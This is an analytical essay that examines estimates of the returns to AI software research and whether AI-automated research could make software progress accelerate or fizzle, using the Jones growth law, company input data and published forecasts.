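# Extrapolating returns to AI software research beyond the observed range of research inputs

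## The exponent and how far it is being stretched

The returns to AI software research measure how much AI software improves when more research goes into it. Economists and AI forecasters use them to study a possible feedback loop. AI systems already do part of AI research. If they did all of it, each improvement in AI software would also enlarge the workforce looking for the next one. Progress could then speed up with each round, or it could die down, because each improvement may make the next one harder to find.

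Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that, in their models, progress can gradually stop even after AI systems take over the research completely, if ideas get harder to find quickly enough or some other input runs short. They therefore reject the certainty of the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

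Much of the dispute is over one exponent. Researchers have estimated it from years when research effort grew about as fast as companies could hire people and buy chips, but forecasters apply it to a future in which AI systems might multiply that effort a thousandfold.

### Software efficiency and research effort

Software efficiency, written A, is how much AI performance a unit of computing yields. It doubles when the same result needs half the compute. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, contestants try to train a small language model to a set prediction error (the "loss") in the least time on eight chips of a fixed type. The model is the same size as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. In an April note, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors. Between May 2024 and March 2026, these records cut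 the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, so A rose about 31-fold on this narrow task.

Research effort (E) is the combined input to software research: human researchers, AI researchers, and compute for experiments. It is much harder to count than A. In the speedrun, METR attributed 6.7-fold of the 31-fold gain to ideas that contestants took from published papers and software libraries, so a headcount of the 36 contributors would leave out much of the research behind the records. To combine unlike inputs, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each by its share of research spending. If salaries take a third of the budget, a 30 per cent rise in staff counts as a 10 per cent rise in effort. The method assumes that a lab spends its money where it expects the most benefit.

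### The Jones law

The formula that links the two quantities comes from the study of whole economies. Around 1990, several economists built growth models in which more researchers meant permanently faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialised countries contradicted this prediction, and altered the model to fit. In his version, the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the population grows, not its size.

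Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the law in a form that suits software as well as economies:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ only sets the scale. The two exponents carry the content.

The exponent on effort, lambda (λ), measures how strongly the rate of progress responds to current effort. Doubling effort doubles the growth rate if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ = 0.5, because researchers working in parallel partly repeat one another's work. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, covering research well beyond software, that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

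The exponent on difficulty, beta (β), measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as A rises. With β = 0.5, a fourfold rise in A halves the growth rate that a given effort can sustain. With β = 0, improvements get no harder to find, and if λ is also one, the formula becomes Paul Romer's older model, in which a workforce of constant size keeps A growing at a constant rate for ever. The speedrun has looked a little like the β = 0 case. METR (2026) revisited it in July and estimated that each 1 per cent improvement took roughly 16 hours of human labour, with no clear rise since January 2025. METR's researchers had expected the hours to increase. The estimate rests on two interviews and a language model's guesses about how long each contribution took, so it illustrates a low β more than it provides evidence for one.

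Neither exponent is easy to observe alone. Their ratio is easier, and the reason matters for everything that follows. Suppose that effort and software efficiency each grow at a steady rate, a condition that economists call balanced growth. The left side of the law is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. That can happen only if E^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β:

λ × (growth rate of E) = β × (growth rate of A)

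The growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E equals λ/β. This ratio, the returns to research (r), is the number of times software efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. If r = 1.4 and research effort doubles every year, software efficiency doubles 1.4 times a year. An analyst who knows the two growth rates can calculate r without knowing λ or β.

The law also implies that if effort is constant and β is above zero, the growth rate of A falls as A rises. A human workforce of fixed size therefore makes slower and slower proportional progress. The steady gains of the past required growing effort.

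### Closing the loop

What changes when AI systems do the research is that the supply of effort comes to depend on A. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* works through the simplest case. (Epoch AI is a research institute that studies trends in AI.) Let A stand for the number of human-equivalent research hours that a unit of computing can produce, let c stand for the stock of computing, and keep c fixed. Then

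E = c × A

If software efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Put this into the Jones law and collect the powers of A:

growth rate of A = θ × (cA)^λ × A^(−β) = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

Since θ and c are constant, the growth rate changes only with the last factor. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. If λ is smaller, the exponent is negative and growth slows. If they are equal, growth stays steady, so the threshold is a ratio of r = 1.

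Cunningham and colleagues reach the same threshold by adding two effects of a 1 per cent rise in A on the absolute amount of improvement per year. Allowing only for greater difficulty, that amount would rise by (1 − β) per cent. The larger AI workforce adds another λ per cent. Growth accelerates if the sum exceeds 1 per cent, which again means that λ exceeds β. They call this outcome self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress whose growth rate keeps rising with no growth in outside inputs such as people or chips. Epoch AI borrows the terms "foom" and "fizzle" for the outcomes above and below the threshold.

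An example shows how far growth diverges between r above one and r below one. If λ is one, the growth rate of A varies as A to the power 1 − 1/r. That power is about 0.29 at r = 1.4 and about −0.43 at r = 0.7. Both cases start at a pace that would double A in one year if it held.

| Doublings of A so far | Growth rate at r = 1.4 (start = 1) | Years taken | Growth rate at r = 0.7 (start = 1) | Years taken |
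|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.23 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 0.05 | 62 |

After ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold rise, growth is about seven times faster than at the start in the first case and about twenty times slower in the second. Those doublings would take ten years at a steady growth rate, but they take less than five in the first case and more than a working lifetime in the second. The first doubling, however, takes 0.9 years in the first case and 1.2 in the second, a gap that could easily be missed in noisy data.

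In the example, r alone determines only whether growth speeds up or slows down. The size of the change also depends on λ, because the exponent λ − β equals λ × (1 − 1/r). A smaller λ makes both outcomes less extreme. With λ = 0.5, ten doublings at r = 1.4 raise the growth rate 2.7-fold instead of sevenfold, and at r = 0.7 they cut it by a factor of 4.4 instead of twenty. For any r above one, the formula implies that A reaches infinity at a finite date (a little over five years in the table's first case), so it must stop describing real software before then.

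The argument also depends heavily on the step E = cA, which counts only thinking as a research input. Researchers need compute to test their ideas too, and Epoch AI warns that if better software does little to reduce this need, the simple model overstates the case for acceleration. The loop depends on AI systems that take less compute to run, but many of the available figures, including the speedrun, track systems that take less compute to train, and the two kinds of efficiency may not improve together.

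Published estimates of r for software fall on both sides of one. A forecaster predicting which of the table's two cases will occur therefore has to consider both whether the estimate is accurate and whether it still holds under conditions unlike those that produced it. Those conditions could change in two different ways.

### The level of software

The forecast may carry A far beyond its present level, but a further thousandfold gain would be only slightly larger than the gain already made. By the measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is nine and a half doublings, compared with ten for a thousandfold gain. METR finds the 700-fold figure reassuring, as a sign that many more efficiencies remain. It is a fairly weak sign, since past gains do not show where the efficiency limit lies.

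Two analyses disagree about the 700. METR traces a figure of 707 to the economist Parker Whitfill, who compared training times on the same hardware. His total includes gains from getting a chip to do more operations per second, for instance by using lower-precision arithmetic. Hans Gundlach found a cost reduction of only about 75-fold. They agree much more closely on the number of arithmetic operations needed, which fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years, that is a 27- to 41-fold reduction, or about five doublings.

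A third figure is close to the 700 but does not support it, because it measures something different. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduced in January, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the cost of training a model of GPT-2's quality at about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 now, a 600-fold fall. OpenAI used Google's chips of that period and Karpathy used a much newer Nvidia machine, so better and cheaper hardware accounts for part of the drop.

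All of these figures concern a tiny model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) show that the measured rate of progress depends on the scale of the model and on the older algorithm used as the baseline. The same succession of models can show exponential progress against one baseline and none against another. They also find faster gains at large scale. For language models in general, Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate by Anson Ho and others that software efficiency in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, triples every year. Seven years at that pace would raise efficiency about 2,200-fold.

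So on a log scale, a further thousandfold increase is somewhat smaller than the growth of the last seven years by one estimate, about equal to it by another, and twice as large by the least generous. Assuming that β will hold over that range is a real assumption, but an ordinary one, that a trend with a long record will last for about as long again.

### The flow of effort

The other distance is in the amount of research done per year, and the record helps less here. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year in the early 2020s. A growth rate of 0.85 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.3-fold, is within that range and multiplies the workforce by e^2.55, or roughly 13, over three years. If experimental compute is included and total effort triples each year, as in their calculation, the increase over three years is 27-fold. A thousandfold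 increase in the same period, or in a few months, is far outside anything in these data.

Ordinary hiring would eventually raise research effort as far as a sudden surge would. At a growth rate of 0.85 a year, effort grows a thousandfold in about eight years, with no break from the past. During this balanced growth, effort and difficulty rise together, so the product E^λ × A^(−β) stays constant. Every year of data is then in one sense the same observation of a certain growth rate of A and just enough effort to sustain it, and more years at that pace don't add a new kind of case. In a sudden surge, effort jumps before A has changed. The product departs from its past value, and the formula has to be used to predict a growth rate that nobody has observed.

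That growth rate depends on λ alone. If effort rises a thousandfold overnight, the law multiplies the growth rate of A by 1000^λ. Suppose that A was tripling every year beforehand. With λ = 1 it would now double every five and a half hours. With λ = 0.5 it would double every week, and with λ = 0.3 every month. All three are compatible with the same r, provided that β is in proportion, and so all three fit a history of balanced growth equally well. (The first is hard to take literally. Karpathy's training run for a model of 2019 quality lasted three hours, so there would be time for one such run, perhaps two in quick succession if the second were faster, before A had doubled.)

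The jump is also large when measured in cumulative effort. When λ is one, the law has an exact solution, in which A^β rises in step with all the research ever done. If effort has always grown at 0.85 a year, all past research amounts to about 1.2 years of work at the present rate. One year at a thousand times the present rate would then add about 850 times as much research as the field has ever done. By comparison, an ordinary year of growth at the old rate multiplies the total by 2.3.

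The researchers who fit the law are aware of the gap. Erdil and colleagues recommend it for cases where steadily growing inputs should eventually produce steady growth in A, that is, for balanced growth and the approach to it. They also report that models using the available input series often do no better than a model with λ = 0, in which effort has no effect. The data are therefore least informative about λ, the exponent that matters most in a surge. Cunningham and colleagues state that r equals the ratio of the two growth rates only on or near a balanced path, and they do not expect this to last if AI-driven research pushes the field off that path. They list measuring returns away from it as future work.

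Some inputs have started to grow faster than hiring ever did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI systems on internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1 per cent to grow so much, and spending on AI labour is only one part of total effort. Cunningham and colleagues did not have the spending figures, but they judged that this part was probably still small compared with salaries and experiments, and they left their estimate of growth in total effort at threefold a year.

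## What the data from 2012 onward say about returns

To estimate r for AI, researchers usually divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The division is exact only under balanced growth, but the Jones law also shows how far it misses in other conditions. Take the logarithm of both sides of the law and ask how much each side changes in a year. Let s stand for the yearly change in the logarithm of software's growth rate, so that s is about 0.1 if the growth rate rises by 10 per cent a year. Then

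s = λ × (growth rate of E) − β × (growth rate of A)

Under balanced growth s is zero, which gives the plain ratio. In general,

r = (growth rate of A + s/β) ÷ (growth rate of E)

The plain ratio therefore comes out too low while software progress is speeding up and too high while it is slowing down.

How long such an error lasts depends on λ. When effort starts to grow at a new pace, the growth rate of A moves towards a new steady value. Near that value, the gap closes at a yearly rate of roughly λ times the growth rate of effort. If effort grows 3.2-fold a year, the gap halves in about seven months with λ = 1, but in two years with λ = 0.3. Using a different method, Erdil and colleagues similarly conclude that the ratio works well if effort rises steadily and λ is large, but can be misleading if λ is small. For a chess engine with detailed records, the ratio was almost three times the r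 they fitted to the full series.

Fitting the full series is the better method, but few fields have the data for it. An analyst needs at least four measurements of A to determine the law's three constants, and more if the data are noisy. Even a long record may not help if effort and output rise together. In data on the American economy from 1948 to 2014, the number of researchers and the productivity of labour and capital have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 yearly observations therefore carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three would if the two variables were uncorrelated. The correlation affects the estimate of r much less.

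### One growth rate per field

Most kinds of AI software have no yearly data series, only an average growth rate over several years. Erdil and colleagues therefore use Bayesian inference to estimate λ and β from a single data point. They start with a very wide prior for each exponent, with a median of one and a 90 per cent range from 0.08 to 12.7. They add random noise to the Jones law so that the observed gain in A, given the growth in research effort, has some probability under every pair of exponents. They then give more weight to the pairs that make this gain more likely.

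In computer vision, the compute needed for the same performance halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the amount of practice needed halved every 11 months between 2015 and 2019. To measure research effort, Erdil and colleagues used OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, to count the different authors who published on each subject.

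The median estimate of r is 1.44 for vision, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.82 to 2.42, and 1.58 for reinforcement learning, with an interval from 0.46 to 3.67. Medians for two kinds of mathematical solver also exceed one. These intervals are wide, but one observation appears to have narrowed them a great deal from the prior's range of 0.03 to 37.5.

Some of that precision comes from the set-up, though. Erdil and colleagues chose the prior so that steady growth in both effort and efficiency would be the typical outcome. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives 1.45 for vision and 1.66 for reinforcement learning, very close to the medians. For these two fields, the method roughly amounts to adding error bars to this balanced-growth ratio. The error bars are useful, but they depend on the Jones law being correct, which a single data point cannot test.

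The data constrain the separate exponents only loosely. The median λ is 1.41 for vision and 1.48 for reinforcement learning, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. λ is supposed to capture duplicated work, which would have the opposite effect. The interval for vision runs from 0.29 to 6.0, so the data are also consistent with ordinary diminishing returns.

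These series also match the feedback loop poorly, because the loop depends on the compute needed to run AI systems. The vision data measure training compute, and the reinforcement learning data measure the amount of practice. Epoch AI warns that neither fits the model exactly. An r above one in either field does not by itself imply acceleration.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) extended the method to language models, measuring effort by the number of papers that OpenAlex classes under both natural language processing and deep learning. Their central estimate of r is higher for language models than for vision or reinforcement learning, and the entire 90 per cent interval is above one. This would be good evidence for returns above the threshold if the paper count measured effort well, but Ho and Whitfill consider it a poor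 measure. They recalculated r from an AI company's spending and staff.

### Staff and compute at one company

The second calculation uses OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. All rates are in natural logarithms per year. Ho and Whitfill put the growth of compute at 1.3, or 3.7-fold a year, from the company's annual spending on it. They put the growth of staff at 0.85, or 2.3-fold. They weight the two by their shares of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, a compute share of 59 per cent. Counting only research staff, but including their shares in the company and a broader set of research costs, raises it to about 75 per cent. They use the average, 0.67:

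growth rate of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

Effort thus grew about 3.2-fold a year. For software efficiency they use a growth rate of 1.1, or threefold a year:

r = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The weight given to compute hardly changes the estimate, because compute and staff grew at fairly similar rates. A compute share of 59 per cent gives 0.99 and a share of 75 per cent gives 0.93. The choice between papers and company inputs matters much more, since it moves the estimate across the threshold. The 0.96 is a return to total effort, including compute, so a surge of AI labour without more compute for experiments could achieve less.

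In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues arrived at almost the same answer. In their figures, effort and software efficiency both triple every year, so r is exactly one. This is only weak confirmation, because Whitfill co-authored both calculations and both rely on the same threefold figure for software.

The input figures are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. In a footnote, Ho and Whitfill say that OpenAI "more than doubled" its stock of compute in the last year and that AI companies almost double their staff every year. If both inputs only doubled annually, effort would grow at 0.69 a year and r would be 1.6. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled a longer record that might settle some of this, covering research compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their staff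 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with the 0.85.

### How fast software efficiency grows

Effort grows 3.2-fold a year, so r exceeds one only if software efficiency grows faster than that. The usual estimate of efficiency growth is threefold a year, which is close enough to 3.2-fold that a small error could change whether r exceeds one.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score on standard tests of predicting text halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on the scores of about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. A scaling law relates such scores to a model's size and the amount of its training data. Ho and colleagues added a yearly improvement to that law, as if each model were somewhat larger and had somewhat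 more data than it did, and found the rate of improvement that best fitted the scores.

Those limits correspond to yearly gains of 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold, which imply r values of about 1.4 and 0.5. In Epoch AI's February 2026 survey, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reports that a later recalculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. Those gains imply an r between 0.35 and 3.6, so the most cited growth rate does not determine whether r is above or below one.

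Several other estimates are close to threefold. Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker found threefold, according to the survey, though Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work as 3.5-fold. A February 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a threefold estimate that Gundlach and others derived from the prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Amodei's figure is an executive's guess and the Gundlach estimate is based on what users pay rather than on what training costs.

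Estimates based on newer models and broader tests are higher. A 2025 analysis by Ho and others, which placed many benchmarks on a common scale, gave a main estimate of sixfold, with a range of twofold to 50-fold across families of models. Two other methods in the same analysis gave 10-fold and 20-fold. Ho's best guess, including the later stages of training, is now about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to 50-fold.

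The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI.) For each of several capability levels, its author, Aaron Scher, found the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the fall in compute over time. The weighted mean of the slopes is a 60-fold fall per year, and the median is 16-fold. According to Ho, Scher's overall guess is 20-fold.

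| Source of the growth estimate | Yearly gain in software efficiency | Reported range | r if effort grows 3.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, models of 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | 0.96 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) | 0.96 |
| Ho and others, combined benchmarks, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%) | 1.6 |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) | 2.0 |
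| Scher's overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) | 2.6 |
| Weighted mean from MIRI | 60-fold | not given | 3.6 |

The last column changes more slowly than the second because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain. Under the balanced-growth formula, raising the yearly gain from threefold to 10-fold roughly doubles estimates of r, whereas Ho writes that it should raise them "several-fold".

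Neither the highest nor the lowest estimates in the table are very reliable. The trend lines behind the high estimates often pass through only a few models. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, it would compound to more than 200 million-fold in a year (5^12). At one capability level, Scher's method gives 30,000-fold. In the thread under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, one contributor preferred the median because the high estimates rest on so few models, but also expected the true rate to be higher than the estimates because they leave out closed models whose training compute is unknown.

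Ho has doubts about his own 10-fold figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so at that pace the newer design would be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs do not look different enough to explain such a gap. Better training data may account for much of it, and so may distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model and count the saving as software progress, so A appears to grow faster than it does.

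Other errors in measuring output bias the estimates in both directions. Companies can tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally better at other work, which also inflates the growth of A. The threefold figure excludes everything after pretraining, including the training that produces reasoning models, so it is probably too low for software as a whole. Ho and colleagues also assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any one time. Whitfill has argued that this alone could make the true growth rate as much as nine times slower than their estimate, or considerably faster. Some of the measured gain may also come from larger training runs rather than from research, since the innovations covered in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* explain less than 100-fold of an estimated 22,000-fold improvement before accounting for scale.

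### Errors in the measure of effort

The best-known fault in the data on research inputs is that AI companies use ideas from research they did not fund. Language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to work in computer vision. OpenAI also draws on academic research, much as the NanoGPT contestants drew on published papers.

If outside research grew as fast as the companies' own, leaving it out would not affect r, because the formula uses only growth rates. But Ho and Whitfill think that staff and compute grow more slowly in academia. If they are right, company figures overstate the growth of total effort and make the estimate of r too low. Suppose outsiders supply half of the relevant effort and their input grows 1.6-fold a year, the rate that the reinforcement learning estimate implies for authors in that field. Total effort would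 then grow at about 0.8 a year, and the estimate of r would rise from 0.96 to 1.4. The correction would be smaller if academic ideas tend to fail in large training runs, which Ho and Whitfill also raise as a possibility.

Counts of papers and authors are more likely to make r too high, because they leave out the compute used for experiments. The vision estimate implies that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year. If total effort in vision had instead grown 3.2-fold a year, as it did at OpenAI, the same software progress would give an r of 0.8 instead of 1.44. Nobody has good data on how universities' experimental compute has changed over time, so there is no simple way to correct the author count. Irrelevant papers bias the result only if their share of the total changes over time.

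The company figures also have faults. Ho and Whitfill estimate the growth of compute from annual spending, but a dollar buys more computation each year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that spending must be adjusted for input prices to measure effort, and that no ready-made price index exists for AI research. If compute became 30 per cent cheaper every year, its true growth would be about 1.66 instead of 1.3, and r would fall from 0.96 to 0.79. Staff numbers probably bias r in the opposite direction, because they include people who do no research. If sales and support teams grew faster than research teams, effort grew more slowly than headcount and r is too low.

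The calculation omits spending on training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, notes that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as he can tell. He thinks it plausible that such spending grows three- to fourfold a year. If so, omitting it barely changes the estimate of r, because the included inputs grow at about the same rate.

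The assumption of constant progress is harder to correct. Ho and colleagues built a steady exponential trend into their model, so we cannot tell from their average whether progress sped up or slowed down. Ho and Whitfill suggest that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models. If the growth rate of software efficiency were rising by 20 per cent a year, s would be 0.18, and the formula at the start of this section would raise r from 0.96 to 1.1 with β = 1, or to 1.5 with β = 0.3. The size of the correction is therefore uncertain, because we cannot determine β from the AI data.

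An average also combines figures from different periods. The threefold gain is for models from 2012 to 2023, while the OpenAI inputs begin in late 2022. If effort grew more slowly in the earlier period, r for that period was above 0.96. Ho's 10-fold guess is for recent progress, and it implies an r of 2.0 only if effort still grows 3.2-fold a year. The jump in OpenAI's use of AI for internal coding suggests that total effort may now be growing faster. A 10-fold gain in software efficiency would give an r of 1.4 if effort grew fivefold a year, and 1.0 if it grew 10-fold.

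## The view that the fitted exponent carries over

Nobody in this debate expects r to stay the same for ever. Forecasters who apply today's estimates to an AI workforce make a narrower claim: an r fitted to human research is the best available guide to the first several doublings of software after AI takes over. The fullest case comes from Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

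Eth and Davidson imagine AI systems that can do every task in AI research, and they hold the stock of computing fixed once those systems exist. They estimate that a company with enough chips to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it in 2025, and many millions within a few years. They expect the AI workforce to match the output of millions of top human researchers, though perhaps not at first, because the earliest systems may need far more computing for each task.

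They use the same r for this workforce as for people. Their r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research, not yearly research, doubles. Under balanced growth, cumulative and yearly research grow at the same rate, so an estimate of r for one also applies to the other.

Proponents of a constant r point to other technologies. Transistors and solar panels have followed experience curves over several orders of magnitude, with each doubling of cumulative output cutting the cost by about the same percentage. The comparison is loose because experience curves track units produced rather than research done. Eth and Davidson themselves accept that the formula may be wrong.

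### From vision data to a probability

They start from the median of 1.4 that Erdil and colleagues found for computer vision. As a rough check, they also look at algorithms of every kind. The median class of algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year on very large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year, which suggests an r of about 4. They advise readers to be especially cautious about this figure, and rightly so, because very few programmers invent algorithms.

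The loop depends on the compute needed to run AI systems, while the vision data measure the compute needed to train them, but Eth and Davidson argue that the two fall at similar rates. OpenAI found that the compute needed to run an image recognition system of fixed accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, halving about every 15 months. The compute needed to train one halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. These figures are good evidence for one task in one period. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) still describes the relation between the two kinds of returns as unknown and calls for a measure of software that weighs both.

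The vision figure leaves out improvements that developers make after pretraining, through fine-tuning, tools or better prompts. These gains multiply with those from pretraining. Anthropic once estimated informally that they were equivalent to a threefold increase in training compute every year, compared with 2.8-fold for better training algorithms. If both figures are right, software doubles about twice as often as it would from pretraining gains alone, and r doubles too. Eth and Davidson treat a factor of two as the upper end.

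The adjustment for capability is the most important and the hardest to measure. Better software can make an AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run, and Eth and Davidson think the gain in capability matters more. Companies usually use a gain in training efficiency to train a stronger model, and most of AI's economic value has come from new abilities rather than cheaper versions of old ones. Eth and Davidson therefore count any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would.

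The Jones law shows what this change of units does. The simple loop used E = cA, so that doubling A doubled research effort. Suppose instead that effort rises as A to some power φ. Then

growth rate of A = θ × (cA^φ)^λ × A^(−β) = θ × c^λ × A^(φλ−β)

Growth speeds up if φλ is larger than β, that is, if φ × r is above one. Davidson puts φ at about 2, in which case any r above 0.5 in training efficiency would be enough. He estimates from small machine learning experiments that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and from studies of human productivity that it is worth about 2.5. Eth and Davidson include this factor in r itself.

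*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives a less favorable account of φ. In its model, people keep a share of research tasks that shrinks as AI improves. In the long run, φ settles at the smaller of two numbers, one for how quickly better software gets more out of the available compute and one for how quickly the human share stops holding research back. Progress accelerates only if the returns based on the smaller number exceed one. Very efficient AI researchers would therefore be of limited use if they took over the last human tasks slowly. The model does not directly contradict Eth and Davidson, whose calculation begins after people have stopped doing any of the research, but it suggests that much depends on whether that ever happens.

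With both upward adjustments, Eth and Davidson estimate r at about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because the vision data leave out experimental compute, which would stop growing in their scenario. They give a 30 to 60 per cent probability that software progress would accelerate on fixed hardware if people did nothing to prevent it.

The range is roughly what one would expect from the arithmetic. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 2 on a log scale, it has an even chance of being above one. Davidson has also given a single number for each step in a separate calculation:

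| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| × 2 | Better software also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| × 0.75 | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | Researchers get no new scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | Returns diminish faster as software improves | 1.2 |

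Even on Davidson's own account, the exponent carries over only in part. The factor of 9/16 is there because researchers may have picked the easiest improvements at each new scale as hardware grew, and on fixed hardware they would have no new scales to turn to. Measurements that follow one fixed level of performance should exclude this effect. OpenAI's halving time of 16 months comes from such a measurement, whereas the estimate behind the 1.4 uses nine months, so Davidson scales r by the ratio. The concern still stands, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute and fairly small ones at low compute. The last row allows for an approaching efficiency limit, a decline that Davidson and Houlden also simulate.

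He gives r a range from 0.4 to 3.6, evenly spread on a log scale. This implies a 58 per cent chance that r is above one, which is close to the top of the range in the joint paper. The adjustments are large but nearly cancel out, and a moderate change to any of them would alter the forecast. If φ were 1 instead of 2, the median of r would be 0.6 and the chance that r exceeds one would be about 27 per cent.

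The result also depends on the starting estimate. Replacing the estimate of 1.4 for vision with the 0.96 that Ho and Whitfill calculated from OpenAI's staff and compute gives a median of 0.8 and a chance of about 40 per cent. This substitution is rough, because the 0.96 already counts compute as an input and the deduction for compute would have to change too. The range of 30 to 60 per cent therefore seems a fair summary of the uncertainty, but it comes mostly from judgements about the adjustments and only slightly from measured returns.

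### How fast the forecast would run

Eth and Davidson are more cautious about the initial jump than their constant r might suggest. They took software efficiency to be doubling about every six months, and guessed that full automation would shorten this to a month or two. That is a three- to sixfold speed-up from a workforce they expect to be orders of magnitude larger. Under the Jones law, this speed-up implies a λ between 0.24 and 0.39 if effort rises a hundredfold, or between 0.16 and 0.26 if it rises a thousandfold. Their guess therefore allows for a lot of duplicated work or a shortage of compute.

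To illustrate what follows, they count capability as well as efficiency, start with a doubling time of one month, and ignore duplication from then on. With r = 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. By the same method, a thousandfold improvement would take about six months with Davidson's median of 1.2, as progress sped up, and about two years with an r of 0.8, as it slowed down. Both would be very fast by present standards, largely because of the initial jump.

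Training takes time, which could disrupt the acceleration. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could use part of each software gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. Training would then delay the acceleration without preventing it, provided that r stayed above one after subtracting the gains used to shorten runs.

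### Greenblatt's even odds

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also gives about a 50 per cent chance that software progress will run away on its own, which he defines as a gain of more than 500-fold beyond the existing trend, or roughly five extra years of progress. He starts from language models instead of vision models. By his figures, software efficiency grows three- to fourfold a year and compute grows fourfold. Staff numbers have roughly tripled each year, but he thinks average quality has fallen, so he counts this as a doubling. To allow for duplicated work, he reduces the doubling to 1.6-fold (2^0.7).

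To combine staff and compute, he guesses that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, compute gets a weight of 0.4 and labour 0.6:

growth rate of effort = 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6 ≈ 0.84

With software growing 3.5-fold a year, r is ln 3.5 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.5. In the scenario, however, only labour grows, and labour has a weight of 0.6. The number to compare with one is therefore 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. If software grows fourfold a year, it is 0.99. (Greenblatt's first version had an error that made the answer depend on the choice of a year as the unit of time. A commenter supplied the corrected form, and Greenblatt accepted it.)

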